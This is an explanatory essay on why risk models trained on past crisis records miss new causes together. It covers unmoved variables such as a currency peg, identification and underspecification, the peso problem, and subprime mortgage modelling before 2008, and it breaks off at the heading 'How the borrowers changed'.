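# Why AI trained on past crises can miss new causes, and why many models miss them together

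## Learning from past crises: the basic ideas

Banks, insurers, weather services and governments use models trained on historical data to estimate how likely a crisis is and how much damage it would do. These models range from simple regressions to large neural networks, but all of them depend on a crisis record, meaning the historical data on crises and the quiet times between them. A model can perform well for decades and then fail in a crisis whose causes are missing from its record. Many institutions train their models on much the same history, so those models may fail around the same time.

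Suppose twenty banks in one country each train a model to predict which borrowers will default. Each bank hires its own engineers and picks its own method, but all twenty use the same 50 years of loan data: incomes, loan sizes, interest rates, local unemployment, and whether each borrower repaid. The data also include the exchange rate, which never changes because the central bank held the currency at a fixed rate (a "peg") against a larger neighbour's for all 50 years. Many borrowers owe money in the neighbour's currency, because interest rates there are lower. If the peg broke and the home currency lost 30% of its value, these borrowers' repayments would rise by 43% in the currency of their wages. Because the data contain no such fall, none of the twenty models can have learned how it would affect defaults.

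Foreign-currency loans had lower interest and therefore smaller repayments, so for 50 years the borrowers who held them defaulted slightly less often than their neighbours. All twenty models will therefore have learned to score the loans most exposed to a broken peg as a little safer than the rest, which is worse than learning nothing about the currency of a loan.

### What a crisis record contains

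Real datasets tend to contain many observations but few crises. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default*, trained a neural network on 9.6 million monthly observations of 91,767 US commercial mortgages. Those observations span two major shocks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of crises matters more than the number of observations for learning how borrowers behave in a crisis, because loans that go bad in the same crisis share its causes. Some lessons do carry over to a new crisis. The study's main finding was that a property's income predicts default better than the size of the loan relative to the property's value. This held up when the network was trained only on data from before 2008 and tested on the crisis. Both quantities vary from loan to loan in any year, so the network could learn about them from the earlier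 data.

Individual countries have also had few banking crises. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Most countries had at least one, and only five had more than two. A bank that trains a model on its own country's data from the last half century will usually have one or two crises to learn from.

Researchers can find more crises to study by going further back and combining countries. The Jordà-Schularick-Taylor Macrohistory database has yearly figures for 17 advanced economies since 1870. Macro Hive, a research firm, counts 90 financial crises in it up to 2016, or about 3.6% of roughly 2,500 country-years. Hardly any of them fell between 1939 and 1973, so a model trained on those 34 years would have almost no examples to learn from.

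Researchers also have to decide which episodes count as crises. Laeven and Valencia look for significant distress in the banking system together with significant government intervention, and they acknowledge that their numerical thresholds rest on judgement. When Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, failed in March 2023, the central bank's emergency support came to 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities. This was below the 5% threshold, which is partly why the episode is not on their list of systemic crises. The list also omits the failures of three American regional banks that spring, where early intervention stopped the runs from spreading. A model trained on these labels will treat both episodes as non-crises, though they might have counted as crises if the rescues had been slower. *Historical Banking Crises* (Baron and Dieckelmann, 2019) presents a new chronology for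 47 countries because of limitations in the existing ones.

### Fitting a model and testing it

To fit a model is to adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, until its predictions lie as close as possible to the true values. Carbone (2022), in *When not to use machine learning*, observes that almost all supervised learning, the kind in which the training data include the right answers, comes down to shrinking a distance of this sort. In practice the distance is usually an average over all the training cases, and rare cases have little weight in an average. If 2 of the banks' 50 years were crisis years, with equal numbers of loans in every year, then:

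average error = 0.96 × (error in quiet years) + 0.04 × (error in crisis years)

A model trained on 50 years of data, two of them crisis years, might have an error of 1 in quiet years and 10 in crisis years, for an average of 1.36. A rival with errors of 0.5 and 20 has an average of 1.28, so a procedure that minimises average error will pick the rival, even though its error in crises is twice as large. Many modellers square the errors before averaging, which gives large errors more weight and would reverse the choice here. Even then, the model has only two crises to fit, and it may fit details peculiar to those crises as well as their causes.

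The rarity of crises also makes overall accuracy a misleading measure of a finished model. With crises in 3.6% of country-years, a model that always predicts no crisis is right 96.4% of the time. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Minority-Class Financial Distress Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in bankruptcy prediction, where overall accuracy can be high even when the model misses the failing firms.

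Other measures do better, but they can disagree sharply. *ASRI* (2026) presents an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets that scores 0.866 on a common measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen day from the run-up to a crisis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen quiet day, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The same index scores only 0.298 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many of the alarms are false. Both scores can be right because crises are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of crises and goes off wrongly in only 10% of quiet years. Over the 2,500 country-years above, it would catch 81 of the 90 crises but raise 241 false alarms, so three alarms in four would be false. The cryptocurrency index was also tested on only four historical crises.

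Modellers can give rare cases extra weight during training, which often improves detection of crises that are in the record. They can't do this for a crisis that is absent from the record, because it has no cases to weight.

A model's average skill does not show how well it predicts extremes, so that has to be tested on the rare cases themselves. AI weather models now often beat physics-based ones on average, but several studies that compared single-value forecasts reported that the physics-based models still did better on record-breaking events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) instead compared forecasts that give probabilities, and found that the AI models beat the leading European physics-based system on record heat as well.

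The usual safeguard is test data, a part of the record that modellers hold back during training and use only to judge the result. Carbone says test data should be new to the model and should also resemble the situations in which people will use it. The banks' test data meet only the first requirement. If each bank sets aside a fifth of its loans at random, those loans come from the same 50 years under the same peg, and all twenty models may pass with excellent scores. Setting aside the last ten years would be stricter and would catch a model that had fitted the quirks of earlier decades, but the peg held in those ten years too. No test set drawn from this record can therefore expose the models' shared blind spot, a set of cases on which they are wrong and give no sign of it.

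Carbone's general rule is that no such model predicts reliably beyond its data and the prior information built into it. An analyst who understands foreign-currency debt can build the 43% rise in repayments into a model as prior information, without any historical cases. It is harder to say how many borrowers would then default.

### Three gaps in a record

When a crisis is called "unprecedented", at least three different things can be missing from the record, and each calls for a different remedy.

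A tail event is a rare, extreme outcome of a process that is already known. Suppose unemployment in the banks' country never rose above 11% in 50 years, and then reaches 16%. Lost jobs still lead to missed payments in the same way, but on a larger scale. The models have to extrapolate, or predict outside the range of their training data. They will probably predict correctly that defaults rise, but they may badly misjudge how many there will be. A longer record would help, but only slowly, because extreme years are rare.

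The exchange rate is an unmoved variable, a quantity that stayed constant, or almost constant, throughout the record. The banks would learn nothing more about it from another 50 years of data under the same peg, because a quantity that never changes cannot be matched with changes in anything else. They might learn a good deal from a few years of loan data from a country whose currency fell.

A new mechanism is a chain of causes that did not operate in the period the record covers. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, one of the three American banks that failed that spring, withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Laeven and Valencia call the speed unprecedented and attribute it partly to the concentration of large deposits and partly to the ease of withdrawing money online. A run like that in the banks' country could force lenders to stop renewing loans within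 days, and sound firms that had counted on renewal would default. The 50 years of data include many such firms, but none that defaulted this way. Bank runs are old, so this one could also be called a tail event, an ordinary run at record speed. The better label depends on whether the speed only increased the damage or also caused damage in a new way.

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, the economists Hendry and Mizon similarly distinguish an extreme draw from an unchanged distribution from an unexpected shift in the distribution. Their article for the Oxford Martin School explains the difference with dice. A fair die will land on six ten times in a row about once in 60 million tries, which is rare but calculable. If a cheat has hidden a magnet in the game, the odds are different and that calculation no longer applies. Such a shift could come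 from a new mechanism or from an unmoved variable that starts to move. These two causes deserve separate names because an analyst can find an unmoved variable in advance by checking the data's columns, whereas a new mechanism may have no column.

As events unfold, it is hard to tell an extreme draw from a shift in the distribution. One extreme value is consistent with either, but several in a row point to a shift. Hendry and Mizon calculate that two successive draws ten standard deviations from the mean have a probability below 1 in 10,000 if the draws are independent and the distribution has not changed. Hendry was teaching at the Bank of Japan in March 2009 when news came that Japanese exports had fallen 40% in a year. When asked to forecast the next month, he proposed another 40% fall. The audience expected a return towards the mean, which would have been reasonable after a single bad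 draw. The annual fall reached 70% before exports recovered.

Philosophers described the underlying problem long before AI existed. David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, argued that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that experience cannot prove this assumption because any such proof would already rely on it. Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gave the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, Russell considers the reply that the future has always resembled the past so far, and answers that this is experience of "past futures", while the question is about "future futures". A high score on the banks' test data is likewise evidence about past futures. But Hume's doubt applies equally to all forecasts,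 so it cannot help a bank decide which ones to distrust. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, drew a more useful distinction between risk, where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, by calculation or from past statistics, and uncertainty, where they do not, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Defaults in an ordinary recession come close to risk, and the first break of a 50-year peg is uncertainty. Spitz and Desbiey, in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, add "deep uncertainty", where people cannot even list the possible events, as is the case with many new mechanisms.

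### Why pooling helps with some errors only

Knight's distinction matters in practice because pooling turns risk into a nearly fixed cost. A champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so Knight treats the loss as an expense like wages. Fire insurance pools risk across many buildings, so someone who owns only one can also treat it as a regular expense.

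Predictions can be pooled in the same way. Suppose each of the twenty models forecasts the share of loans that will default next year, and the true figure is 3%. One bank's engineers left out small loans and another's chose a cruder method, so some forecasts are too high and others too low. Errors are independent when knowing that one model is wrong on a case doesn't help predict whether another is wrong on it. If the models' errors are independent, have no overall tendency to be too high or too low, and are typically one percentage point in size, they will largely cancel, and the average of all twenty forecasts will typically be off by only about 0.2 points.

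Now the peg breaks and 12% of loans default. The twenty forecasts are still scattered around 3%, because no bank had data that pointed to a higher rate. Averaging them gives 3%, which removes the scatter but leaves an error of nine percentage points. Adding a hundred more banks with the same data would not reduce that error. These errors are correlated, meaning that the models tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. A shared blind spot is the set of cases that all the models get wrong at once.

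Laeven and Valencia note that banking crises rarely stay within one country, because they come from common shocks or spread across borders. The fall in oil prices that began in late 2014, for instance, hit Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad together. The 164 crises they record therefore provide fewer than 164 independent lessons, and a model trained on many countries learns less than that number suggests.

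The chance that every model is wrong on the same case depends on how much the models have in common, and their agreement beforehand is a poor guide to that chance. A regulator who surveyed the twenty banks a month before the peg broke would find twenty forecasts close to 3%, and might well take this as confirmation, even though all the models had learned about the exchange rate from the same 50 years of evidence.

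## Why a record says nothing about a variable that never changed

The twenty banks could not have learned the effect of the exchange rate from their own loans, however good their engineers were, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the default rate y depends on the exchange rate x along a straight line:

y = b + wx

Here x is the price of the neighbour's currency, b is a baseline, and w is the effect on y of a one-unit rise in x. If x had taken two different values, the banks would have two equations and could solve for both b and w, ignoring random noise. Under the peg, x has the same value c in every row of data, so every row gives the same equation, y = b + wc. The data therefore determine the sum b + wc, but any values of b and w that give that sum fit the data equally well.

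With c = 2 and b + wc = 5, the pairs (b, w) = (1, 2), (5, 0) and (9, −2) all fit the data perfectly. If x moves to 3, they predict 7, 5 and 3. The prediction is always 5 + w, and because the data don't limit w, the prediction could be any number.

This is a failure of identification, meaning that the data cannot determine the effect one wants to know. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) gives an exact test for linear models. A combination of parameters is identified if all parameter values that produce the same fitted values also give the same value for that combination. By this test, b + 2w is identified but w alone is not. Sample size doesn't matter, as *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) points out, because the test concerns what an infinite sample would show.

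*A general theory of identification* (2020) uses the term "identification region" for the set of values consistent with both the data and the assumptions. The region is a single number for b + 2w and the whole number line for w. Further assumptions can narrow a region. If an analyst assumes that a more expensive foreign currency never reduces defaults, w cannot be negative, and the forecast at x = 3 becomes "5 or more".

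The exchange rate matters most to people who owe foreign currency, so a realistic model must let its effect differ for them. Let f be 1 for a foreign-currency loan and 0 for any other, and write y = b + wx + vf + ufx, where u is the extra effect of the exchange rate on foreign-currency borrowers. With x fixed at c, this becomes (b + wc) + (v + uc)f. The banks can estimate v + uc, the slightly negative difference in default rate between foreign-currency loans and others, but they cannot estimate u. A model that leaves u out will keep predicting that foreign-currency loans default slightly less often, even after the peg breaks.

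### How software fills the gap

A fitted model still makes a prediction when x changes, so something other than the data must determine w. One common rule is to take the smallest-norm fit, the pair with the lowest b² + w². Among pairs with b + 2w = 5, that is b = 1, w = 2, so the model predicts 7 when x is 3. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. Because x is 2 in the training data, each step changes w by twice as much as b, so gradient descent reaches the same pair if both parameters start at zero.

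The prediction of 7 depends on how the bank records the exchange rate. If the bank records it in hundredths, so that it moves from 200 to 300, the smallest-norm fit predicts about 7.5. If the bank records the distance from the peg, which moves from 0 to 1, the same rule predicts 5.

Many pipelines remove constant columns before training. H2O, a machine-learning platform, does so by default, and its documentation page *ignore_const_cols* describes these as columns "from which no information can be gained". That is correct for the training data, but removing the column also removes the only input through which a later change in the exchange rate could alter the forecast. The feature selector described in scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.VarianceThreshold* also removes constant columns by default. A function for the statistical language R, documented in mlr's *Remove constant features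 from a data set*, can also drop columns that are almost constant.

Other pipelines keep the column and standardise it, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A constant column has a standard deviation of zero, so scikit-learn's *StandardScaler* divides by 1 instead, and the column becomes all zeros. Gradient descent updates a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on this column never changes during training. In a linear model that starts from zero, the weight stays at zero. In a neural network, it usually stays at the small random number it started with, and when the peg breaks, the network multiplies the new exchange rate by that number.

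Weight decay, a widely used technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Fitting the data normally increases useful weights again, but it has no effect on the weight of an all-zero column. If that weight shrinks by 0.01% per step, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps.

Decision trees split cases at a threshold, such as "income below 30,000". If the exchange rate is constant in the training data, every threshold leaves all the cases on the same side, so the tree cannot split on it and its forecast is the same at any exchange rate. When every column is constant, the tree-building library LightGBM warns that there are "no meaningful features", according to its *FAQ*.

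Bayesian models start from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the modeller believes before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior. If the column measures distance from the peg, w doesn't affect how well the model fits the data, so the posterior for w equals the prior (provided the prior treats w as unrelated to the default rate at the peg). Modellers usually centre such priors on zero. Carbone notes that models of this kind return to their prior average when they are far from their data. One advantage of these models is that the prior's width shows how uncertain the forecast is. If the prior's standard deviation is 2, the forecast at x = 3 is 5 give or take 2. But the width is also an assumption, and a bank that reports only the central forecast leaves out the uncertainty.

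Twenty engineers could therefore choose among five quite different methods, and nearly all of them would still forecast about 5. They would arrive at "no effect" because they follow the same conventions for handling a column that contains no information.

### Variables that hardly changed

Many pegs allow the exchange rate to wobble a little, which makes w identified in principle. In practice the estimate may be useless. If the noise is independent from one observation to the next and x is the only input, the standard error of the estimated effect, meaning its typical error, is about

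σ/(s√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in y, s is the standard deviation of x, and n is the number of observations. With n = 200 and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.07 when s = 1 and 3.5 when s = 0.02. In the second case, a true effect of 2 could easily come out as −1 or 5.

The bank would need 2,500 times as many observations to bring the error back down to 0.07 with s = 0.02. If the 200 observations are quarterly, they cover 50 years, and the bank would need 125,000 years of data. Adding more loans from the same quarters hardly helps, because all loans in a quarter face the same exchange rate and national shocks.

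Penalties on large weights, such as weight decay, shrink an estimated effect most when the variable has barely changed. In ridge regression, the simplest version, the model keeps a fraction ns²/(ns² + λ) of the estimated effect, where n is the number of quarters, s is the variable's standard deviation and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, it keeps 99.5% of the effect when s = 1 but only 7% when s = 0.02, so it again forecasts almost no effect. Standardising the column first removes most of this shrinkage, but the remaining estimate is mostly noise. All twenty banks have lived through the same 200 quarters, so their estimates would share much of that noise.

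The formula also assumes that the relationship stays linear for changes larger than the small ones in the record. A household that copes easily with a 1% rise in its repayments may default after a 43% rise, so even a precise estimate from small changes could be wrong for a large one. Both problems arose with US house prices before 2008, the subject of the next section.

### Variables that moved together

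Even if an input varied a great deal, the data can't identify its effect if another input always varied with it. Suppose that under the peg the home interest rate always stayed two points above the neighbour's. In the data, defaults rise by 0.6 points when both rates rise by one point, so the two effects sum to 0.6. After the peg breaks, the central bank raises the home rate by ten points while the neighbour's doesn't change. If the home rate caused the whole effect, defaults rise by 6 points. If the neighbour's rate caused it all, defaults don't change. The smallest-norm fit splits the effect equally between the two rates and predicts a rise of 3 points.

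D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated data from the early weeks of an outbreak. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, so the susceptible share of the population barely changes, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The data determine only this difference, just as the banks' data determine only b + wc.

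A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.45 per day and D = 4 days. Their curves start out the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected with the first disease, compared with about 12% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of parameters that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The training procedure returned different pairs depending on its starting value of D.

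They found a similar problem in real genetic data, where many variants nearly always occur together. They built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, each using a different selection of one variant from every linked group. The models performed about equally well on people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and it was only weakly related to their performance on the first population (a rank correlation of 0.135).

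### Variables nobody recorded

Some variables that never changed have no column in the record. If the banks' country has had the same bankruptcy law for 50 years, no bank would think to add a column for it.

Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, studied what a model can still learn about a missing variable. In their example, one laboratory records patients' lifestyles, blood tests and illnesses, and another records blood tests and genomes but no illnesses. The second laboratory wants to use the first one's model, but if it relies on the blood tests alone, its predictions ignore the genome. Guo and colleagues considered requiring the two laboratories' predictions to agree on average for each blood result. They proved that for any prediction rule that meets this requirement, another rule also meets it and differs from the first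 by as much as one likes.

They also found a way to make progress under stronger assumptions, including that the causes are independent and the random noise has a known form. Genomes differ among the first laboratory's patients, so they affect the pattern of the model's errors, which contains information about how strongly genomes matter. This works only for a hidden variable that varied, so the errors contain no information about the effect of a bankruptcy law that was the same for every borrower.

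### How likely is a first move?

The record contains some evidence about how often the peg breaks, which is a separate question from how much damage a break would do. If the chance of a break in any one year is p, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly chance of up to 5.8%, or about a 45% chance of at least one break in a decade.

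*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a quick version of this calculation for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event. After n cases without the event, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. For 50 years without the event, this gives 6% a year.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of an upper limit. It adds two imaginary years to the 50 on record, one with a break and one without, which makes the chance of a break next year 1/52, or 1.9%. Over a decade, the same reasoning gives about 16%. The rule assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand. Another standard "neutral" starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1/102 for next year, about half as much.

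*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that neutral priors can conflict in this way and recommends using what is known about the event. It also warns against using the upper limit as the estimate, because the apparent caution can lead to bad decisions later. A bank that priced its loans on 5.8% would charge three times as much for this risk as one that used Laplace's rule.

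All these figures assume that the chance of a break is the same every year and that the years are independent. Both assumptions are often wrong for pegs. A central bank defends a peg by selling its foreign currency reserves, and as these run out, the chance of a break can rise from very small to nearly certain within months. The figures also assume that nobody picked this country because its peg had lasted, which matters because a search among surviving pegs will always turn up long records without a break.

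Even with a perfect estimate of p, the banks would not know how much damage a break would do. If a break raises defaults from 3% to 12%, as in the earlier example, a 1.9% yearly chance of a break adds an average of 0.17 percentage points to annual defaults. But the banks cannot get the 12% figure from their record. Extreme value statistics, which estimates events stronger than any on record, cannot provide it either, because it extrapolates from moves that did happen.

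### The peso problem

Economists met a related difficulty in Mexico, where the central bank had held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar for many years, yet interest rates stayed higher than in the United States. Going by the record, an investor could borrow dollars, lend pesos and keep the difference, so lenders seemed to be mispricing peso loans year after year. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float and it fell 46%, according to the encyclopedia article *Peso problem*. Lenders had been charging more because the peso might fall, even though the data did not yet include such a fall.

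If lenders thought a 46% fall had a 10% chance each year, they would need about 4.8 percentage points of extra interest to break even on average. In every year without a fall, that extra interest would look like free profit.

Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that standard tests of currency market efficiency are not always valid when there is a small chance of a large change. He studied the market in marks and pounds during the German hyperinflation. The Philadelphia Fed (2000) also applied the idea to stocks and bonds, whose prices can look flawed because they reflect the possibility of extreme outcomes that have not happened. Farhi and Gabaix (2016), in *Rare Disasters and Exchange Rates*, built a model in which the changing probability of rare disasters explains several puzzles about exchange rates.

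Market prices can therefore contain information about a break that past defaults do not. This information is hard to extract because an interest gap mostly reflects the probability of a fall multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of a 46% fall justifies about the same gap as a 20% chance of a 23% fall. Part of the gap may also compensate investors for bearing risk, and the gap doesn't show how many borrowers would default.

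Foreign-currency loans are cheaper partly because lenders in the home currency want compensation for a possible fall in its value. When the banks' models score these loans as safer, they wrongly treat the market's compensation for that risk as a sign of safety.

### Equal test scores, different models

The data leave far more combinations of parameters free in a large neural network than in the banks' straight line. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. To test whether this mattered in practice, they trained the same network several times, changing only small things such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

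In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. These copies performed similarly on the camera types in the training data but diverged on a type missing from it. Camera type had varied in training, but it had never taken that value.

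In a hospital example, D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 patients to predict kidney injury. Fifteen versions of the model had nearly equal test scores. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell, and the differences between versions grew. Altering the data also changed some of the models' decisions, and in two versions that differed only in their random seed, most of these changes were for different patients or times.

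*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates how much more evidence is needed to show that one medical-imaging model is better than another when results vary between random seeds. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proved that more data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity if some combinations of inputs never occur. Whatever method a learner uses, its worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement among the models that fit. If the only models that fit the banks' record predicted 3 and 7, any forecast would miss at least one of those values by 2 or more.

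Khanzadeh and colleagues also ran an experiment with images of three handwritten digits. Large digits (5 to 9) were always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could get every answer right by reading either the shape or the colour. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on held-out images, but they had learned to read the colour. When the researchers edited a single digit so that its shape and colour no longer matched, the networks gave the wrong answer, judged by shape, 26% of the time. Giving one digit in ten a random colour during training, so that colour sometimes varied independently of shape, reduced this error rate to 3%.

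D'Amour's retina models gave different predictions on images from the new camera, while the colour-reading networks all relied on the same shortcut. Comparing models is a useful safety check when chance settles what the data leave open, because their predictions will then tend to differ once a previously constant input changes. If a shared convention or an easy shortcut settles it, the models will make the same wrong predictions. This is usually the case with a constant exchange rate, because most pipelines set its effect to zero.

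### Getting the missing effect from elsewhere

A bank can use theory, or data from another country, to estimate an effect that is missing from its own record. Researchers in other fields routinely use outside evidence this way. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use studies of patients to estimate how long people stay infectious, and surveys of social contact to estimate transmission. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on uncertainty in finance, gives an example from economics. Even infinite data on past prices and quantities cannot separate supply from demand, because each observation is a point where the two curves cross. Economists can separate them by adding data on household income and production costs, if income shifts only demand and costs shift only supply.

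Banks can calculate the 43% rise in repayments directly. To estimate a default rate from it, a bank must assume how households will respond. It could assume, for example, that they will react to a more expensive currency as they did when higher interest rates raised repayments by the same amount. That may be too optimistic, because a currency crisis can also cause borrowers to lose their jobs.

A bank that uses data from a country whose currency fell must assume that w is the same in both countries, or differs for reasons the bank can measure. The baseline b can differ by any amount. Suppose defaults on foreign-currency loans there rose by 12 percentage points, but a third of the borrowers were paid in foreign currency and were unharmed. The rise among the other two thirds was then 18 points. If nobody in the bank's own country is paid in foreign currency, 18 is the better estimate, and a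 bank that used 12 would underestimate the damage by a third. The bank can make this correction only if someone recorded which currency those borrowers were paid in. Differences in bankruptcy law or in the government's response would need separate corrections.

Adding such knowledge doesn't have to reduce a model's accuracy on test data, since all the candidate models fit about equally well. In the hospital example, a version trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to prostate cancer and examines the effect of building doctors' expectations into a risk model. But you can't tell from ordinary test data whether the added knowledge is right.

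Khanzadeh and colleagues tested a method that starts with a list of possible explanations for a network's behaviour. It edits the network's inputs until all the remaining explanations agree, then certifies them as correct. The certificate is reliable only if the true explanation was on the original list. When they built networks that worked in a way missing from the list, 97% of runs in the hardest setting ended with a false certificate. Twenty extra edits chosen at random exposed 69% of these false certificates.

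A bank can't move the exchange rate to see what happens, so it has to test its assumption on other countries' currency crises, and only a few of those may resemble its own situation. If all twenty banks take their estimate of the exchange rate's effect from the same foreign crisis, they will no longer assume that the effect is zero, but any error in that estimate will be in all twenty models.

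## US house prices before 2008

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American lenders greatly increased their subprime lending, or home loans to people with weak credit records. Investment banks pooled these mortgages and sold investors bonds that paid out as the borrowers repaid. When house prices fell after 2006, far more borrowers defaulted than most models had predicted, and the losses set off the 2008 financial crisis.

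Unlike the pegged exchange rate in the earlier example, which never moved, American house prices changed a great deal, almost always upwards. Modellers therefore had some evidence about how prices affect defaults, but they had to extrapolate to estimate the effect of a large national fall.

### What the record contained

Das (2025), in *New AI models risk economic amnesia*, writes that risk models failed largely because a nationwide housing collapse "had not occurred in modern financial history". This is true only in the narrow sense that the national average dollar price of houses never fell by much between the 1950s, when good American mortgage data begin, and 2006.

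US house prices fell nationwide during the Great Depression. They also fell sharply in the oil-producing states in the mid-1980s and in the North East in the early 1990s. In Japan, Sweden and Finland, prices fell nationally in the 1990s. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) quotes analysts at one bank who wrote in December 2005 that US house prices had not fallen year on year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank had already objected that such claims ignored inflation. In real terms, US house prices had fallen many times.

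Before 2008, how likely a national fall in US house prices looked depended on which data an analyst used. R Street's *Economic crises are invariably failures of the imagination* quotes the banking scholar Charles Goodhart, who notes that a loss of more than 3% or 4% on houses spread across regions would have looked highly improbable in a regression on 50 years of national data. Prices then fell by 27% over six years. Foreign data would have shown that national falls happen, but not whether the US boom would end in one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, noted that prices had risen faster in many other rich countries and that some, such as Canada, escaped a sharp fall.

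The record of subprime loans was much shorter. Hardly any existed before 1998, and the industry's main database had little on loans made before 1999, so nearly all the subprime borrowers in it had lived through rising prices. In June 2005, analysts at one bank declined to project losses for price falls of more than 2.5%, because their data contained no meaningful falls.

Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, tried to fill this gap by hand. In written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), it said that its new subprime model had at first predicted smaller losses than its analysts thought realistic. In 2006 Moody's therefore added the effect of falling home equity (the part of a house's value that the owner doesn't owe to a lender), which was absent from the historical data. Its analysts still had to decide how far prices might fall. Nicolas Weill, a Moody's executive,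 recalled that forecasters had expected national prices to fall by perhaps 10%, or 15% at worst.

### What analysts expected a fall to do

Gerardi and colleagues asked whether the industry had misjudged the effect of a price fall or the chance of one. They read reports from five investment banks, whose names they replaced with letters. In August 2005, analysts at one of these banks set out five scenarios for bonds backed by that year's subprime loans:

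| Scenario | House price growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | slowing to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

In the meltdown scenario, the analysts expected losses of 17.1% of the amount lent. Over the next three years, house prices did slightly worse than in that scenario, and by August 2008 the implied losses on similar bonds were between 17% and 22%. The analysts had closely estimated the effect of a fall, but they gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%, so it added only about 0.9 percentage points to their average expected loss. A probability of 25% would have added 4.3 points.

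Events with a 5% probability do happen, so the fall alone does not prove that the analysts' estimate was too low. But they gave an 80% chance to price growth of about 5% or more when some economists were arguing that houses were already overvalued. Optimism also continued after the boom ended. Another bank announced signs of stabilisation in house prices in December 2006, and titled a September 2007 report "Near the bottom on HPA" (home price appreciation). The title of its November report began with "UGLY!"

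Analysts could estimate the effect of a fall in house prices without having seen a national one because prices had grown at different rates in different places. One bank's 2006 comparison of cities found that 20% of loans were delinquent in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since borrowers took out their loans, compared with 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's estimates to a 20% fall in prices and got a delinquency rate of 35% and losses of 4% after two years. The actual figures were 39% and 4.27%.

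The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) misjudged the effect of falling house prices. In September 2005 it tested a severe scenario in which prices fell by 30% for half the loans and 10% for the rest. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade bonds, which agencies consider reasonably safe. Analysts at one of the banks ran the same scenario and predicted more than twice the losses.

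Gerardi and colleagues also fitted default models to data that ended in 2004, then gave them the actual house prices that followed. For people in Massachusetts who bought homes with subprime loans in 2005, a model fitted to data from 2000–04 predicted 63% of the foreclosures that had occurred by the end of 2007. A model fitted to data from 1990–2004 predicted only a third of them, even though its data included the regional crash of the early 1990s.

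The longer record did worse because it contained few subprime buyers like those of 2005. Its subprime buyers were 3.35 times as likely as others to lose their homes, compared with 5.47 times in the shorter record. The shorter record had almost no owners who owed more than their houses were worth, but the model's curved formula happened to extend correctly to such owners, which a straight-line formula could not have done. An analyst in 2005 had no national fall in house prices against which to check the formula.

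The effect of a fall in house prices was therefore partly known, and most of the banks' analysts misjudged its likelihood more than its effect. But even when given the actual prices, the models failed to predict more than a third of the foreclosures on the 2005 loans.

### How the borrowers changed

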